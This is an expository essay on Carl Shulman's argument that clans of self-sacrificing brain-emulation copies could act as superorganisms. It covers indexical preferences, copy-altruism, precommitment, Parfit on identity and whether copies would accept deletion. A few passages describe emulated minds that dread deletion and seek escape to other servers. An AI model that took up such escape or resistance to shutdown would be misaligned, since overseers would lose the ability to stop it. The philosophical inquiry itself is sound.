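# Clans of Self-Sacrificing Brain Emulation Copies: Could They Act as One Organism?

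## Brain emulations, copy clans and Shulman's argument

A whole brain emulation is a software model of a particular human brain, detailed enough to think and behave as that person would. Nobody has built one, but several writers have tried to work out what an economy containing emulations would look like, because emulations, unlike all earlier workers, could be copied. Carl Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that copies of one suitable person could accept deletion, hold to one shared goal and act together somewhat like ants in a colony. He thought competition would favor such groups over emulations that put their own survival first.

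The argument is about what would happen if emulations became cheap enough to replace human labor in almost every occupation. It leaves aside whether an emulation would have experiences, since the economics depends only on what emulations do.

### What an emulation is

Researchers in the field use "emulation" more narrowly than "simulation". *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) adopts a distinction that Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom drew in 2008. A simulation gives the same outputs as its target when it gets the same inputs. An emulation does so by implementing the same internal causal dynamics, at some chosen level of biophysical detail. The report gives the example of a language model trained on a person's diary. The model may reproduce the diarist's style and opinions, but if someone asks about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions,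 it will most likely invent one. An emulation would retrieve the memory or report that it has none. Shulman defines emulation more loosely, as software that reliably mimics the behavior of a human brain, but his argument needs something close to the strict sense because it relies on copies keeping the original's loyalties in situations that the original never faced.

Whoever controls the hardware running a brain emulation can save its complete state and start any number of copies from the file. Each copy starts with the same memories and habits, then has its own experiences. The controller can also end a copy, replace it with an earlier version of itself, or run it faster or slower. In *The Age of Em*, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) estimates that the cost of running an emulation would be roughly proportional to its speed, over a range of at least a millionfold above and below the human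 rate. An hour of thought would therefore cost about the same whether it took an hour or a few seconds by the clock. He also estimates that storage would be cheap enough for an emulation to save an archive copy at least every five minutes of its subjective time.

Actual research is a long way from this. According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no one has yet recorded more than 90 percent of any animal's neurons at once with single-neuron resolution, and complete wiring diagrams, or connectomes, exist only for small organisms. The largest piece of human brain mapped down to the synapses, the contacts between neurons, is about one cubic millimeter of cortex, and proofreaders have fully checked only 104 of its roughly 16,000 neurons. Work on the fruit fly has gone further. *NeuroAI and Beyond* (2026) gives its connectome as roughly 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses, and in 2024 Philip Shiu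 and colleagues turned the map into a running model by assigning every neuron the same electrical properties. A Russian review, Троицкий вариант — Наука's *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), reports that some of the model's predictions held up in living flies and some did not. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems connected a fly brain model to a simulated body, and its chief executive announced an uploaded fruit fly, but the company's technical account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026), describes a work in progress. After the release of a new map of a male fly's whole central nervous system prompted similar demonstrations, Patrick Mineault (2026) answered in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* that "we have not uploaded flies", because a wiring map omits, among much else, the exact strength of each synapse. Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*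 offers one fairly hopeful estimate, that the first human brain will run on a computer within the next few decades, but not within the next few years.

### The vocabulary, with one example

If a contract lawyer called Ruth agrees to a brain scan, the resulting software is her *emulation*, or *em* in Hanson's short form. The *template* is the source of the copies, which may be Ruth herself or a stored version of her emulation. A *saved state* is a snapshot of the emulation at one moment, such as Tuesday at nine, when Ruth had slept well and had just read a client's file. Operators could start ten or ten thousand copies from that snapshot. All the copies that descend from Ruth, from whichever snapshot, make up her *clan*.

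A *spur*, in Hanson's terminology, is a copy that does one short task and then ends or retires, such as a Tuesday Ruth who reviews a single lease and stops an hour later. A *reset* replaces a running copy with a fresh copy of an earlier saved state. If one of the Ruths has come to loathe the client by Friday, the firm can end her and start Tuesday's Ruth again. *Divergence* is the growth of differences in memory, skill, belief or values among copies after they separate, as happened to the Friday Ruth. It is not always a fault. A Ruth who has spent a year on shipping disputes and one who has spent it on divorces have each learned something the other lacks, though by then they may also want different things.

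An *indexical preference* is one that refers to whoever holds it. If Ruth wants a certain forest to survive, every copy of her wants the same thing. But if she wants to survive herself, each copy wants her own survival, so two copies with identical minds can come into conflict over the last free server.

*Agency cost* is what an organization loses because the people who act for it have aims of their own, including the expense of watching them and paying them to behave. A law firm whose associates pad their hours pays for both the padding and the auditor. *Mind theft* means taking and running a copy of an emulation without its consent or its clan's. A technician who leaves with Tuesday's copy of Ruth on a drive could run any number of copies of her for a rival without the other Ruths learning of it.

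Shulman uses *superorganism* to mean a group of related emulations whose members are each ready to sacrifice themselves for the group's shared aims. A clan is defined only by descent, so it need not be a superorganism, and its members may be in conflict with one another. Suppose, though, that the Ruths all want to pay for a children's hospital, and the copy working on the lease lets the firm end her at five o'clock because that leaves more money for the hospital. If the other Ruths would do the same, they form a superorganism.

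### From Hanson's uploads to Shulman's superorganisms

Most of the ideas behind Shulman's argument were in print sixteen years before his paper. In *If Uploads Come First*, an article in the magazine *Extropy*, Hanson (1994) supposed that people would learn to model small units of the brain before they learned to write software with human-level intelligence. They could then move a mind to a computer without understanding how the whole mind works, much as a programmer ports a program to a new machine.

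Hanson's central case was a contract lawyer who is offered a loan to buy hardware to run a copy of herself. She accepts if the copy can expect to earn enough to repay the loan and still find life worth living. The same reasoning applies to each further copy until the wage for contract law has dropped to the least she will work for. A few such lawyers would be enough to pull wages down to near the lowest that any of them accepts, and a large share of all contract lawyers would then be copies of the lawyer who accepts the least. Hanson also concluded that selection would act quickly on values, because copies inherit them far more reliably than children do. It would favor people who regard the loss of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party at which they were too drunk. He said less about relations within a family of copies, writing that some families might be very loyal and others might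 fight constantly.

*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) asks whether selection among uploads would leave anything worth having. A population of uploads could double in days or less, far faster than any economy could grow to support it. Competition might then favor minds that hand over more and more of their functions to specialized modules until nobody conscious remains, or it might favor conscious workers who do nothing but drudgery. Bostrom thought that only a *singleton*, a world order with a single independent decision-making power at the highest level, could control such a process. A singleton might be a world government, a stable alliance or something looser.

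Shulman brought the two lines together. At the time he was an independent scholar supported by the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, later the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. On 27 January 2010 he gave a seminar at the Oxford Martin School. In its abstract, published as *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence* (2010), he compared groups of self-sacrificing software to social insects and to the cells of a multicellular body. The paper followed the same year. Hanson had mostly asked which individuals would spread, while Shulman asked how the copies of one individual would treat each other and what a group of copies could do if its members did not mind being replaced. He focused on one outcome, the singleton, which he thought superorganisms would make easier to establish, whether with good values or bad ones.

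Hanson replied in *Shulman On Superorgs*, a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, doubting that the gains from shared values would exceed the cost of maintaining them. *The Age of Em* (2016, revised and expanded in 2018) gives his full picture of an emulation economy, in which about a thousand clans earn most of the wages. Clan members trust one another more than families or identical twins do today, and clans borrow money, bear legal liability and negotiate pay as units. They still do business through firms, contracts and law. Despite their disagreement, both Hanson and Shulman expect a world in which a few people's copies do most of the work and most of those copies do not last long.

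### The argument, premise by premise

Shulman's argument has seven premises, though he did not number them. Each is followed here by the title of the later section that covers it.

1. **Copies of one person can share a goal.** Every copy begins with the motives and loyalties of the saved state it came from, so the copies agree at the outset. Shulman adds a reason for them to go on caring about one another. Suppose a woman who cares only about her own future selves is about to become two copies, and she cares equally about both. Her wishes will probably fare best if the two also care equally about each other, so she has a motive to make them that way. See *Whether copies of one person share one goal*.

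2. **Copies can accept deletion.** Some people hold that what matters in survival is psychological continuity. To them, ending a copy and starting another from last night's saved state may look no worse than waking after a night out with no memory of it. Others would call it death and accept it anyway for the sake of a cause, as a soldier might, so long as other copies carry on their projects. Shulman requires the willingness and is indifferent to the reason behind it. See *Whether a copy would accept its own deletion*.

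3. **Someone can find suitable templates and test them.** The best candidates would combine skill at the work with the right values and views about identity. Testers could put copies of a candidate through psychological examinations and staged situations, and could observe the emulation software directly while it runs. What they learn about the saved state's loyalties would apply, at the start, to every copy of it. See *Choosing and testing the person to be copied*.

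4. **Short-lived copies are more productive.** People do their best work for only a small part of the day. An organization could save an emulation at its peak, start a fresh copy from that state for each short task, and delete the copy when the task is done. Shulman thinks this might raise output severalfold on jobs that take less than about an hour. He expects larger gains from experiment: teach thousands or millions of copies by different methods, build the next generation's template from the best of them, and delete the rest to free the hardware. See *Putting short-lived copies to work*.

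5. **Resets stop values from drifting.** Copies that live long enough will change in response to what happens to them. If each one consents to end after a limited time, and a fresh copy of the same saved state takes its place, the clan can field any number of members with the same motives for as long as it likes. See *Keeping copies alike, and what it costs in lost learning*.

6. **Shared values can replace legal enforcement.** A developer who pays for costly research into better emulations must recover the money, and cannot do so if the improved emulation copies itself until wages collapse. Patents and copyrights would help, but with great practical and ethical difficulty, since the incentive to pirate a worker would exceed anything the software trade has known. Members of a superorganism would hold back from excess copying without any court to compel them, and the group could spend the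 profits on further research. See *Governing a clan of copies* and, on theft by outsiders, *Protecting a clan whose members share memories and weaknesses*.

7. **Competition then favors such groups.** When skilled emulations earn more than their hardware costs, people make more of them, until wages fall to the bare cost of running one. At that point even a modest advantage in productivity lets one lineage outbid the others for hardware, and emulations that live on their wages can no longer afford to exist. A country could forbid all this, but in a world economy that might double every few weeks it would soon fall behind a country that did not. See *How far a clan would outcompete other organizations*.

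Shulman concludes that superorganisms would tend to predominate among emulations unless a singleton restrained the pressures that favor them. The argument depends on premise 2 more than its place in the list suggests, because the peak-state worker in premise 4 and the reset in premise 5 both end with a deletion. An emulation that objected would prefer to escape, as Shulman says of self-concerned individuals.

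## Whether copies of one person share one goal

Two copies started from one saved state have the same motives at first, and Shulman builds on that. They may still want different outcomes, because some of those motives may be indexical, meaning that they refer to whoever holds them. For example, each copy may want its own survival, which could set the two against each other over the last free server.

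### The same mind, opposite rankings

In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), John Perry describes following a trail of sugar around a supermarket, looking for the shopper whose sack had torn. The trail grew thicker with every lap until he realized that the sack was in his own cart. He had believed from the start that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped only when he formed a new belief, which he could express only as "I am making a mess". Replacing "I" with his name would not give the same belief because, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* points out, everybody else in the store could have believed that John Perry was making a mess without touching their own carts. Perry concluded that people can be in the same state of mind without believing the same thing. All the shoppers who are ready to say "I am making a mess"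 will look in their own carts, but each has a belief about a different person.

This kind of belief can also turn concern for someone else into concern for oneself. In *His Burning Pants*, McKay (1986) imagines shouting "Drop and roll!" at a man whose pants are on fire, then realizing that he is looking in a mirror.

The philosopher David Lewis extended the point to desire in *Attitudes De Dicto and De Se* (1979). He proposed that to believe something is always to ascribe a property to oneself, and to want something is always to wish to have a property. He borrowed Perry's case of Rudolf Lingens, an amnesiac lost in the Stanford library, and added possible worlds in which two people fit everything Lingens knows about himself, but one finds the way out and the other stays lost. Lingens would be glad to inhabit a world like that if he were the man who gets out, and sorry if he were the man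 who stays lost. Even a complete description of the world would not settle whether he likes it, because he would also need to know which person in it he is. Two newly started copies waiting to learn their assignments are in much the same position.

Lewis's idea makes it possible to state an indexical preference formally. Let *w* be a complete history of the world and *i* an individual in it. Philosophers call the pair (*w*, *i*) a centered world, meaning the world as seen from that individual's place. An impersonal preference assigns a utility *U*(*w*) to the world alone, while an indexical preference assigns a utility *u*(*w*, *i*) to the pair. Lewis thought that decision theory could replace worlds with centered worlds and otherwise change very little. Schwarz's *Lewis on updating and self-location* quotes him as writing, "All else is just as before."

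Suppose two copies, A and B, have the same function *u*. Copy A prefers world *w* to world *v* when *u*(*w*, A) is greater than *u*(*v*, A), and copy B prefers it when *u*(*w*, B) is greater than *u*(*v*, B). Either inequality can hold without the other. For the copies to agree about every choice, including gambles, *u*(*w*, A) must equal *a* × *u*(*w*, B) + *b* for every world *w*, where *a* and *b* are constants and *a* is positive. The simplest way to meet that condition is for *u* to ignore *i*, which makes the preference impersonal.

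Suppose Ruth, the contract lawyer, is about to become copies A and B, and a project will cost copy B $10,000 and earn copy A $30,000.

| Who decides | What the decider counts | Value of the project | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copy A, selfish | A's own money | +30 | Accept |
| Copy B, selfish | B's own money | −10 | Refuse |
| Either copy, impersonal | All the money, for one cause | 30 − 10 = +20 | Accept |
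| Ruth before copying, selfish, with equal odds of waking as A or B | Her own expected money | ½ × 30 − ½ × 10 = +10 | Accept |

The selfish copies have the same utility function but opposite preferences about the project. Ruth is as selfish as they are, and she would sign for the project because she expects to gain 10 from it. When copy B wakes and learns that it is B, it regrets her signature, even though its values have not changed.

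### Where a selfish copy's values come from

In *Where do selfish values come from?*, Wei Dai, who writes on decision theory, lists three possible designs for a mind that behaves like copy B. The agent could care about its own perceptions, like AIXI, a theoretical learner that maximizes the reward signal it receives. It could care about the state of the world, with a detailed description of itself written into its utility function from the start. Or it could begin by caring about everyone and, each time it observes something, stop caring about anyone who has not made the same observation.

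Dai rules out the built-in description for humans because they are not born with one in their brains. That leaves the other two designs, at least as an account of how people start out. An agent that narrows its concern with each observation fits Ruth's case well. Copies A and B would care about each other until one read a note marked A and the other read a note marked B.

Neither of the remaining designs is *reflectively consistent*, meaning that an agent built that way would, on reflection, choose to be built differently. Dai tests for this with a thought experiment called counterfactual mugging. A reliable predictor tosses a coin and asks for a payment if it lands tails. If it lands heads, the predictor gives a larger sum to anyone it predicts would have paid on tails. A selfish agent wants, before the toss, to be the sort who pays, but refuses after seeing tails. Ruth's project has the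 same structure, with two copies in place of the two sides of the coin. The discussion under Dai's post includes a version in which one copy will choose between one unit of pleasure for itself and two units for the other copy. An egoist about to be copied hopes that this copy will choose the two units, but can foresee that it will take the one. The egoist therefore has a selfish reason to stop being an egoist before being copied.

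Stuart Armstrong (2011), in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, reached a similar view while working on problems in which people lose their memories or wake up duplicated. He considers selfishness an unstable concept, because an agent that can change its definition of selfishness will have a motive to do so.

An agent in this position can repair itself in two ways, and the choice matters for a clan. It can freeze its present values, or it can decide that the narrowing was a mistake and rewind to its earlier values. Dai expects an artificial agent of the narrowing kind to freeze. If Ruth freezes her values before she is copied, they will cover both copies. If copy B freezes its values an hour after learning its assignment, it will keep preferring copy B. Rewinding could undo this, since a B that went back to Ruth's values from the day of the scan would care about A again.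 Dai notes that someone who rewinds to before the first observation is no longer selfish at all, and leaves open whether people ought to do any of this.

### Values that do not mention oneself

If Ruth cares only about the children's hospital, her copies have nothing to compete for. Armstrong calls such an agent non-indexical. It puts one cause, such as shareholder value or the coming of the Messiah, ahead of its own life and pleasure. In the example, copy B gladly gives up its 10 because the hospital gets 30.

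Lewis's theory makes values of this kind look odd, since it treats every desire as a wish to have some property oneself. Daniel Nolan (2005), in *Selfless Desires*, objects that many of our desires involve preferences among outcomes in which we do not exist, and that these desires help explain what people rationally do. Anyone who leaves money to a hospital in a will has such a desire. Ordinary people therefore already have some of the desires Shulman needs, but it would be hard to find a person who has no others. A copy of Ruth that wants both the hospital built and a comfortable life will still have a reason to fight the other copies, and how much they fight will depend on how she weighs the two.

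A person can also hold an indexical value without noticing it. Armstrong's example is a pair of nationalists who both believe in "my country right or wrong" but want different things if they live in different countries. Copying reveals such values, although some of them are harmless. When Ruth wants her mother to be well, "my mother" refers to the same woman for every copy, because that reference was settled before the copying. "My client" refers to the same client only until the firm hands out new cases. Two copies of a lawyer perfectly devoted to her client would each try to ruin the other's case if they were on opposite sides of a lawsuit, even though her devotion seems to make her an excellent template.

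Even if copies share a purely impersonal goal, each still has beliefs about itself and needs them to act on that goal. If ten copies want a fire put out, one of them has to notice that she herself is standing beside the extinguisher. Faccio Lima (2025), in *How Do Indexical Beliefs Motivate Group Action?*, extends Perry's argument to groups and holds that a group acts as one only if its members have beliefs of the form "we are in danger", not just the belief that some group is in danger.

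Copies with one goal may also disagree about the facts. Copy A may expect the project to earn 30 for the hospital while copy B, who has read a different file, expects it to earn 5. Hanson made a similar point on Overcoming Bias when he wrote that even perfect value matching is consistent with quite poor coordination. Such disagreement is a milder problem than a conflict of interest, since two copies that want the same result both gain from pooling what they know, while selfish copies may have reason to hide it.

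### Caring about every copy of oneself

In a less demanding arrangement, each copy stays selfish but counts the other copies as part of itself. Armstrong describes a copy that would rather have a chocolate bar than let Cinderella have it, but does not mind whether the bar goes to itself or to another copy. He calls this copy-altruism. A clan of such copies could be completely selfish toward outsiders and still have no internal conflict.

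People might care about their copies only in part. Suppose copy B values each dollar that goes to copy A at some fraction *k* of a dollar of its own. B accepts the example project, which costs it 10 and earns A 30, when 30*k* is greater than 10, so *k* must be more than one third. If the project earned A only 12, *k* would have to be more than five sixths. In general, *k* must be greater than the cost divided by the gain. Copies that cared only partly about each other would therefore accept projects whose gains far exceed their costs. But much of what Shulman hopes to gain from superorganisms comes from many small sacrifices with thin margins, and for those, copies would have to value each other's money almost as much as their own.

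Copies that give one another's interests equal weight could still either add those interests or average them. *The Moral Status of Independent Identical Copies* examines whether doubling the number of identical copies of oneself doubles the value of one's pleasure, and finds no obvious answer even for an egoist. Armstrong shows that the answer affects decisions. Suppose a coin toss determines whether one or two copies of a person wake, and each waking copy can buy, at price *x*, a coupon that pays 1 if there are two. The copies cannot tell how the coin landed, and because they are identical, they all make the same choice. If they care about their total payoff, the expected value of buying is ½(−*x*) + ½ × 2(1 − *x*), or 1 − 3*x*/2, so they buy at any price below two thirds. If they care about their average payoff, it is ½(−*x*) + ½(1 − *x*), or ½ − *x*, so they buy only below one half.

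Copies that use the same rule agree with one another, whether they care about the sum or the average, but the two rules lead to clans of different sizes. A clan of ten members with 6 apiece could become a clan of fifteen with 5 apiece. The sum would rise from 60 to 75 while the average fell from 6 to 5, so a clan that cares about the sum would make the extra copies. Shulman's expectation that superorganisms will hold back from excess copying therefore depends on which values the copies share.

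Shulman's woman who cares only about her own future selves has a motive to make her copies care about each other. Shulman calls these future selves her copy-descendants. Other copies made from the same ancestor are her copy-siblings, and they mean nothing to her. Once she has become B and C, the two are siblings, so unless she has changed them, each will refuse any sacrifice for the other, however good the exchange. She would count every such refusal as a loss, because both copies are her descendants. In the example, a selfish pair forgoes a net 20 that a mutually caring pair would gain. To make the copies care about each other, Shulman suggests the same educational experiments that he describes for raising productivity.

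The argument is sound as far as it goes, and it is surprising because it gets mutual loyalty out of someone who begins with none. But it assumes that she cares equally about both copies. A woman who goes on living in her own body while her emulation starts work in a data center may identify with the person in her body and barely know the emulation. The change must also come before the copying, because it serves the ancestor's aims and not necessarily those of B and C. If B and C are already running and indifferent to each other, each is an ancestor in its own right. By Shulman's reasoning, each then has a motive to make its own descendants loyal to one another but not to the other branch, so the result is two rival families instead of one clan.

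### Agreements made before copying

Ruth could instead leave her copies selfish and bind them to a deal. She signs because she expects to gain 10 from the project. If *p* is her chance of waking as A, her expected gain is 30*p* − 10(1 − *p*), which is positive only when *p* is above one quarter. Someone who felt sure of waking as B would refuse, so assigning the positions by a fair draw after the copying makes such agreements easier to reach. The copies could also sign after they wake but before they learn who is who, since each of them still expects to gain 10.

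Keeping the agreement is harder. Armstrong accepts that an agent can commit itself to a future decision, except when its future self has forgotten the commitment or has different preferences. He notes that selfish copies fall under this exception even when they are identical. B remembers signing and agrees that Ruth was right to sign, but would still prefer to keep the 10, so something other than B's goodwill has to hold it to the deal. Armstrong lists ordinary devices for this, including money in escrow and public promises. An emulation could also have its motives rewritten, but that means giving up on selfish copies and returning to the previous method.

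A payment from A to B would remove most of the regret. If their agreement requires A to give B 15 of its 30, A keeps 15 and B ends up 5 ahead. Any transfer between 10 and 30 leaves both better off. B then has a selfish reason to go through with the project, if it trusts A to pay. Property rights and contracts exist to provide that trust, and a later section compares them with shared values as a way of running a clan. No payment helps if B must give up its own continued existence and minds losing it.

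Hanson thinks agreements of this sort could achieve nearly everything needed. On Overcoming Bias he pointed out that emulations, unlike people, can consent to the terms of their lives before those lives begin. An emulation might agree to start with certain resources and to end when it could no longer cover its costs. He expected some selection for people who accept such terms peacefully, but probably far less than it would take to produce devotion to a superorganism. If he is right, a clan can reach many of the results Shulman wants even though its members want different things. It would have to keep paying for enforcement, though, and copies would have to negotiate any deals that nobody thought of before the copying, when they already know who stands to lose.

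### Reasoning that one's copies will choose alike

Selfish copies might also cooperate without any agreement, simply because they know they are copies. The standard example is the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player does better by refusing to cooperate, whatever the other does, yet both do worse if both refuse than if both cooperate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes it as a conflict between individual and group rationality that can arise even when the players have goals other than their own interest.

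Ruth's project becomes such a game if it runs in both directions. Suppose each copy can give up 10 so that the other gains 30. If both do, each ends up with 20. If neither does, each has nothing. If only one does, it loses 10 and the other gains 30. Refusing saves a copy 10 whatever the other does, so under the usual analysis both refuse.

However, two identical copies facing identical choices will decide alike, and if they know this, they can rule out the outcomes in which only one pays. Each then gets 20 if both pay and nothing if neither does, so a selfish copy pays. Armstrong calls the connection between the decisions a *linking*, a restriction on which pairs of decisions can occur together. A linking is *self-confirming* if the two agents make it true by believing it. "We will decide alike" is self-confirming, but "We will decide differently" is not, because two identical agents who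 both believed it would reason from it in the same way and reach the same decision.

Decision theorists disagree about whether the inference is legitimate. Under causal decision theory, an agent ignores the other copy's choice because nothing the agent does now can cause it. Under evidential decision theory, the agent treats its own choice as evidence about the other's. Under Armstrong's anthropic decision theory, an agent adopts a self-confirming linking with any other agent that would do the same. Armstrong defends the theory by the gains it brings to those who follow it, but does not claim to have settled the disagreement.

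Small differences between the agents need not break the link between their decisions. Armstrong supposes that each agent is devoted to an impersonal cause and has an independent 50 percent chance of valuing the coupon at 5 pence more than its face value, perhaps because it likes the color. The agents can still count on deciding alike at prices below two thirds of a pound and at prices more than 5 pence above that. The link breaks down only at prices in between, where neither agent buys. Two copies of Ruth who had lived apart for a week might similarly keep cooperating in all but the closest cases.

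Differences in role do much more damage. In the original project only B has a decision to make. If B pays, it loses 10, and A has no matching decision that could return the money, so knowing that they think alike gives a selfish B no reason to pay. Cooperation can also fail when both copies have a choice. Suppose A can pay 10 to give B 30, as before, but giving A 30 costs B 35. If both pay, A gains 20 and B loses 5. The pair is 15 better off, but B refuses even if it is certain that A will make the same choice. Armstrong remarks that cooperation between agents in unlike positions becomes a negotiation, because they can disagree about who should get most of the gain, and that his theory is incomplete without an agreed way of dividing it.

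He also imagines a mystical brand that compels anyone who bears it to cooperate with every other bearer. An agent that reasons causally, already has its role and acts in its own interest would not take the brand. A common ancestor of all the agents would want all of them to have it. Emulations have such an ancestor, so the brand could be applied to them, but only before the copies learn their roles. A clan that relied only on its members' reasoning would get cooperation mainly in jobs where they all do the same thing, and most work in an organization is divided into different roles.

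### What twins do in the Prisoner's Dilemma

Identical twins are the closest thing to copies of a person available for laboratory study. In *Cooperation and competition between twins*, Segal and Hershberger (1999) had 59 pairs of identical twins and 37 pairs of fraternal twins, aged from about 11 to 83, play a Prisoner's Dilemma game. They predicted that the more closely related pairs would cooperate more. Their analyses supported a link between the type of twin and both how often and how consistently the partners cooperated. They also examined whether the pattern of responses was related to similarity in IQ and to social closeness, as possible clues to the mechanism.

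The result fits the idea that likeness helps people cooperate, though it is weak evidence about emulations. Identical twins share nearly all their genes but have separate memories and lives, so neither can infer the other's move from her own as two copies of one saved state could. They also know each other and will meet again after the game, which gives even selfish players a reason to cooperate. Likeness is not the only explanation either. *Social development of twins* raises the possibility that having a sibling of the same age teaches children to share, which would make twins in general cooperative regardless of their genes. That alone would not explain a difference between identical and fraternal pairs, but closer friendship between identical twins could, and a friendship formed over years of growing up together is different from the loyalty of newly started copies.

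*Cooperation and competition as a function of zygosity* reports on twins aged seven to nine who played a marble-pulling game. When the twins had to take turns receiving the reward, the fraternal pairs competed more than the identical pairs, as the researchers had predicted. When every success rewarded both children, the identical pairs were markedly more competitive, disputing which end of the apparatus each would use. Differences in how parents said they treated their children did not explain this result.

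The Prisoner's Dilemma gives both players the same choice, which is the easy case for copies. In a harder experiment, one twin would decide alone whether to accept a loss so that the other could gain, as in Ruth's project, and the experimenters would increase the loss until she refused. The ratio of loss to gain at that point would estimate how much each twin counts the other's good as her own. The same procedure would work on a newly started emulation.

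## Whether a copy would accept its own deletion

No payment can compensate a copy that minds being deleted, so Shulman's proposal needs copies that do not mind, or that mind and go ahead anyway. Their attitude matters even though whoever controls the hardware can stop a copy at any moment without asking, because an unwilling copy can do harm before it is deleted. If a copy of Ruth, the contract lawyer, knows that the firm will delete her at five o'clock and dreads it, she has little reason to spend her last afternoon on a lease, and some reason to look for a way onto another server.

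### Three reasons to accept

Shulman describes emulations that might accept deletion for different reasons. A believer in psychological continuity expects to lose only some memories. A soldier would die for a cause, and Shulman thinks she might be willing to die a hundred million times if other copies remained to take up her commitments. A consequentialist judges actions only by their results and would approve of replacing one emulation with another that will do more good.

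On an ordinary day all three would behave alike, but each would refuse under different conditions. Suppose Ruth's copies all want to pay for the children's hospital. A copy with the soldier's attitude will accept deletion as long as she trusts the others to finish the job. If she learns beforehand that they have been diverting the hospital's money, she has a reason to refuse, because nobody is left to take up her commitments.

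A consequentialist copy compares herself with a possible replacement each time she is asked to accept deletion. If she is tired and would earn the hospital only $200 in the next hour, while a new copy would earn $300, she agrees to be deleted. If she has spent the morning learning a client's affairs and a new copy would need two hours to catch up, she objects on the hospital's behalf. The clan would want to hear an honest objection of this kind. But a copy who had begun to want to live could easily persuade herself that she was indispensable, and an observer would have trouble telling the two objections apart.

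She might also count the copies' own lives as part of the good, in which case it matters whether a repeated life adds as much as a new one. In *Replication Ethics*, Kent (2019) imagines emulations sealed off from the outside world so that their lives stay identical, and compares running one woman's life N times, at once or in succession, with running N different lives. If repetition adds little, a consequentialist should be uneasy about filling a server with new copies of Ruth as she was on Tuesday when one copy could have lived on into Wednesday. Working copies get different tasks, so their lives are never exact repeats, but an hour of one lease may be much like an hour of another.

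### What Parfit's theory supports

The view that a copy loses only memories when it is deleted comes mostly from Derek Parfit. His *Reasons and Persons* (1984) argues that what matters in survival is *relation R*, rather than personal identity. Relation R is psychological connectedness or continuity, or both, with the right kind of cause. Two stages of a life are connected when direct links hold between them, as when a woman remembers what she did yesterday or carries out a plan she made then. They are strongly connected when there are enough such links. Parfit suggested a threshold of at least half as many as hold from one day to the next in the life of nearly every actual person. Continuity is a chain of overlapping strong connections. A woman of eighty may remember nothing she did at ten, yet she is continuous with the ten-year-old because each day in between was strongly connected to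 the next.

Relation R requires the right kind of cause. If that cause must be the normal working of a living brain, no emulation stands in relation R to the person scanned. Parfit was inclined to accept any cause, and Shulman's argument depends on accepting almost any.

Parfit argued for putting relation R ahead of identity by imagining an operation that divides a person. Surgeons separate the halves of a man's brain and put each into a new body, where it keeps working with much of his memory and character. The two resulting people are not the same person as each other, so he cannot be both, and nothing favors one over the other. Yet if only one half had lasted, we would naturally say that he had survived, and the success of the other half can hardly turn his survival into a death. Parfit concluded that the man stands in relation R to both people and that this is what he has reason to care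 about.

For emulations, this kind of division, which philosophers call *fission*, would happen every time someone started a copy. Suppose the firm copies Ruth at nine o'clock, planning to end one copy at five and leave the other running. Ruth at nine stands in relation R to both, so she has a successor whatever happens at five, and on Parfit's view she can agree to the plan without agreeing to die. At 4:59, the copy about to be ended is in a different position. She is connected to Ruth at nine, who is connected to the surviving copy, but nobody will remember her afternoon or carry out the plans she made in it.

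Parfit discussed a man in this position. A machine on Earth scans him and builds a replica on Mars, but leaves him with a damaged heart and only days to live. Parfit held that the man should regard the replica's life as about as good as his own ordinary survival. He compared the case to sleeping pills he had taken that erase the memory of the last half hour before sleep. The person awake during that half hour has no psychological successor either, but few people would call the pill fatal.

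### The same question about uploading

In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) applied Parfit's questions to the transfer of a mind into a computer and was less sure of the answers than Parfit. He argues in turn for what he calls the optimistic view, that someone whose brain is scanned and destroyed survives as the upload, and the pessimistic view, that the person dies and a duplicate replaces them.

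In the pessimist's argument, a scan leaves Dave's brain intact, so there are now two conscious beings, BioDave and DigiDave. BioDave seems to be Dave, and DigiDave seems to be a copy with no claim to Dave's house or friends. If Dave does not survive as DigiDave in this case, it is hard to see how destroying his brain could make him survive that way. In the optimist's argument, equivalent circuits replace Dave's brain one percent at a time over a hundred months. No single replacement seems to kill him, so the wholly artificial system at the end seems to be Dave, and replacing everything in an instant makes no obvious difference. Chalmers leans toward optimism but would hesitate before a destructive upload. He thinks the optimist's best answer to the case of the two Daves is Parfit's, that Dave survives as both.

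This leaves the deleted copy in a worse position than the upload, because an upload takes over from someone, whereas a spur is deleted while its sibling keeps running. Chalmers considers that situation by imagining a twin identical to him in body and mind. If someone killed him and spared the twin, he writes, he would die, though the twin's survival might be some consolation. A person could therefore be confident of surviving an upload and still refuse to be the spur.

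*Practitioner forecasts of technological progress in biostasis* (McKenzie, Cerullo and colleagues, 2025) reports that two advocates of emulation, Keith Wiley and Michael Cerullo, a coauthor of the paper, have argued for theories on which every branch immediately becomes a distinct person, so ending any branch is a death. The paper contrasts them with the neuroscientist Kenneth Hayworth, who holds that identity consists mainly in memories. On that view, it may sometimes be permissible to create branches and delete them, as long as the memories persist.

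Neuroscience cannot currently settle which of these views is right, but Kent warns against assuming that nothing ever will. Before the discovery of DNA, someone could reasonably have held that a man whom everyone treated as a child's father was the father, with no further fact to find. Genetics then supplied a further fact that many people care about. A theory of consciousness might do something similar for identity, perhaps by suggesting that a person can have only one successor even when two are functionally identical. Emulations already at work would then have to reconsider what they had agreed to.

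### The forgotten evening

In his summary of *The Age of Em*, Hanson predicts that emulations will see making a copy that ends after a short task "as a part of them they choose not to remember", rather than as death. This is similar to his 1994 comparison with a drunken party and to Parfit's sleeping pill. This view is persuasive for a spur that lasts an hour, but it depends on conditions that do not always hold.

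One problem is that the phrase "chooses not to remember" describes the deletion from the survivor's point of view. The survivor ordered the copy and went on with its day, but the copy makes no such choice at five o'clock. The survivor's experience is also a poor guide to the copy's. Suppose Ruth has made a spur, or short-lived copy, every morning for five hundred days. She remembers making each copy and carrying on, but she has no memory of being the copy, because the copies' memories ended with them. She will probably be relaxed about the practice. The spur she makes on day 501 has the same reassuring memories, but finds for the first time that she is the one who will end.

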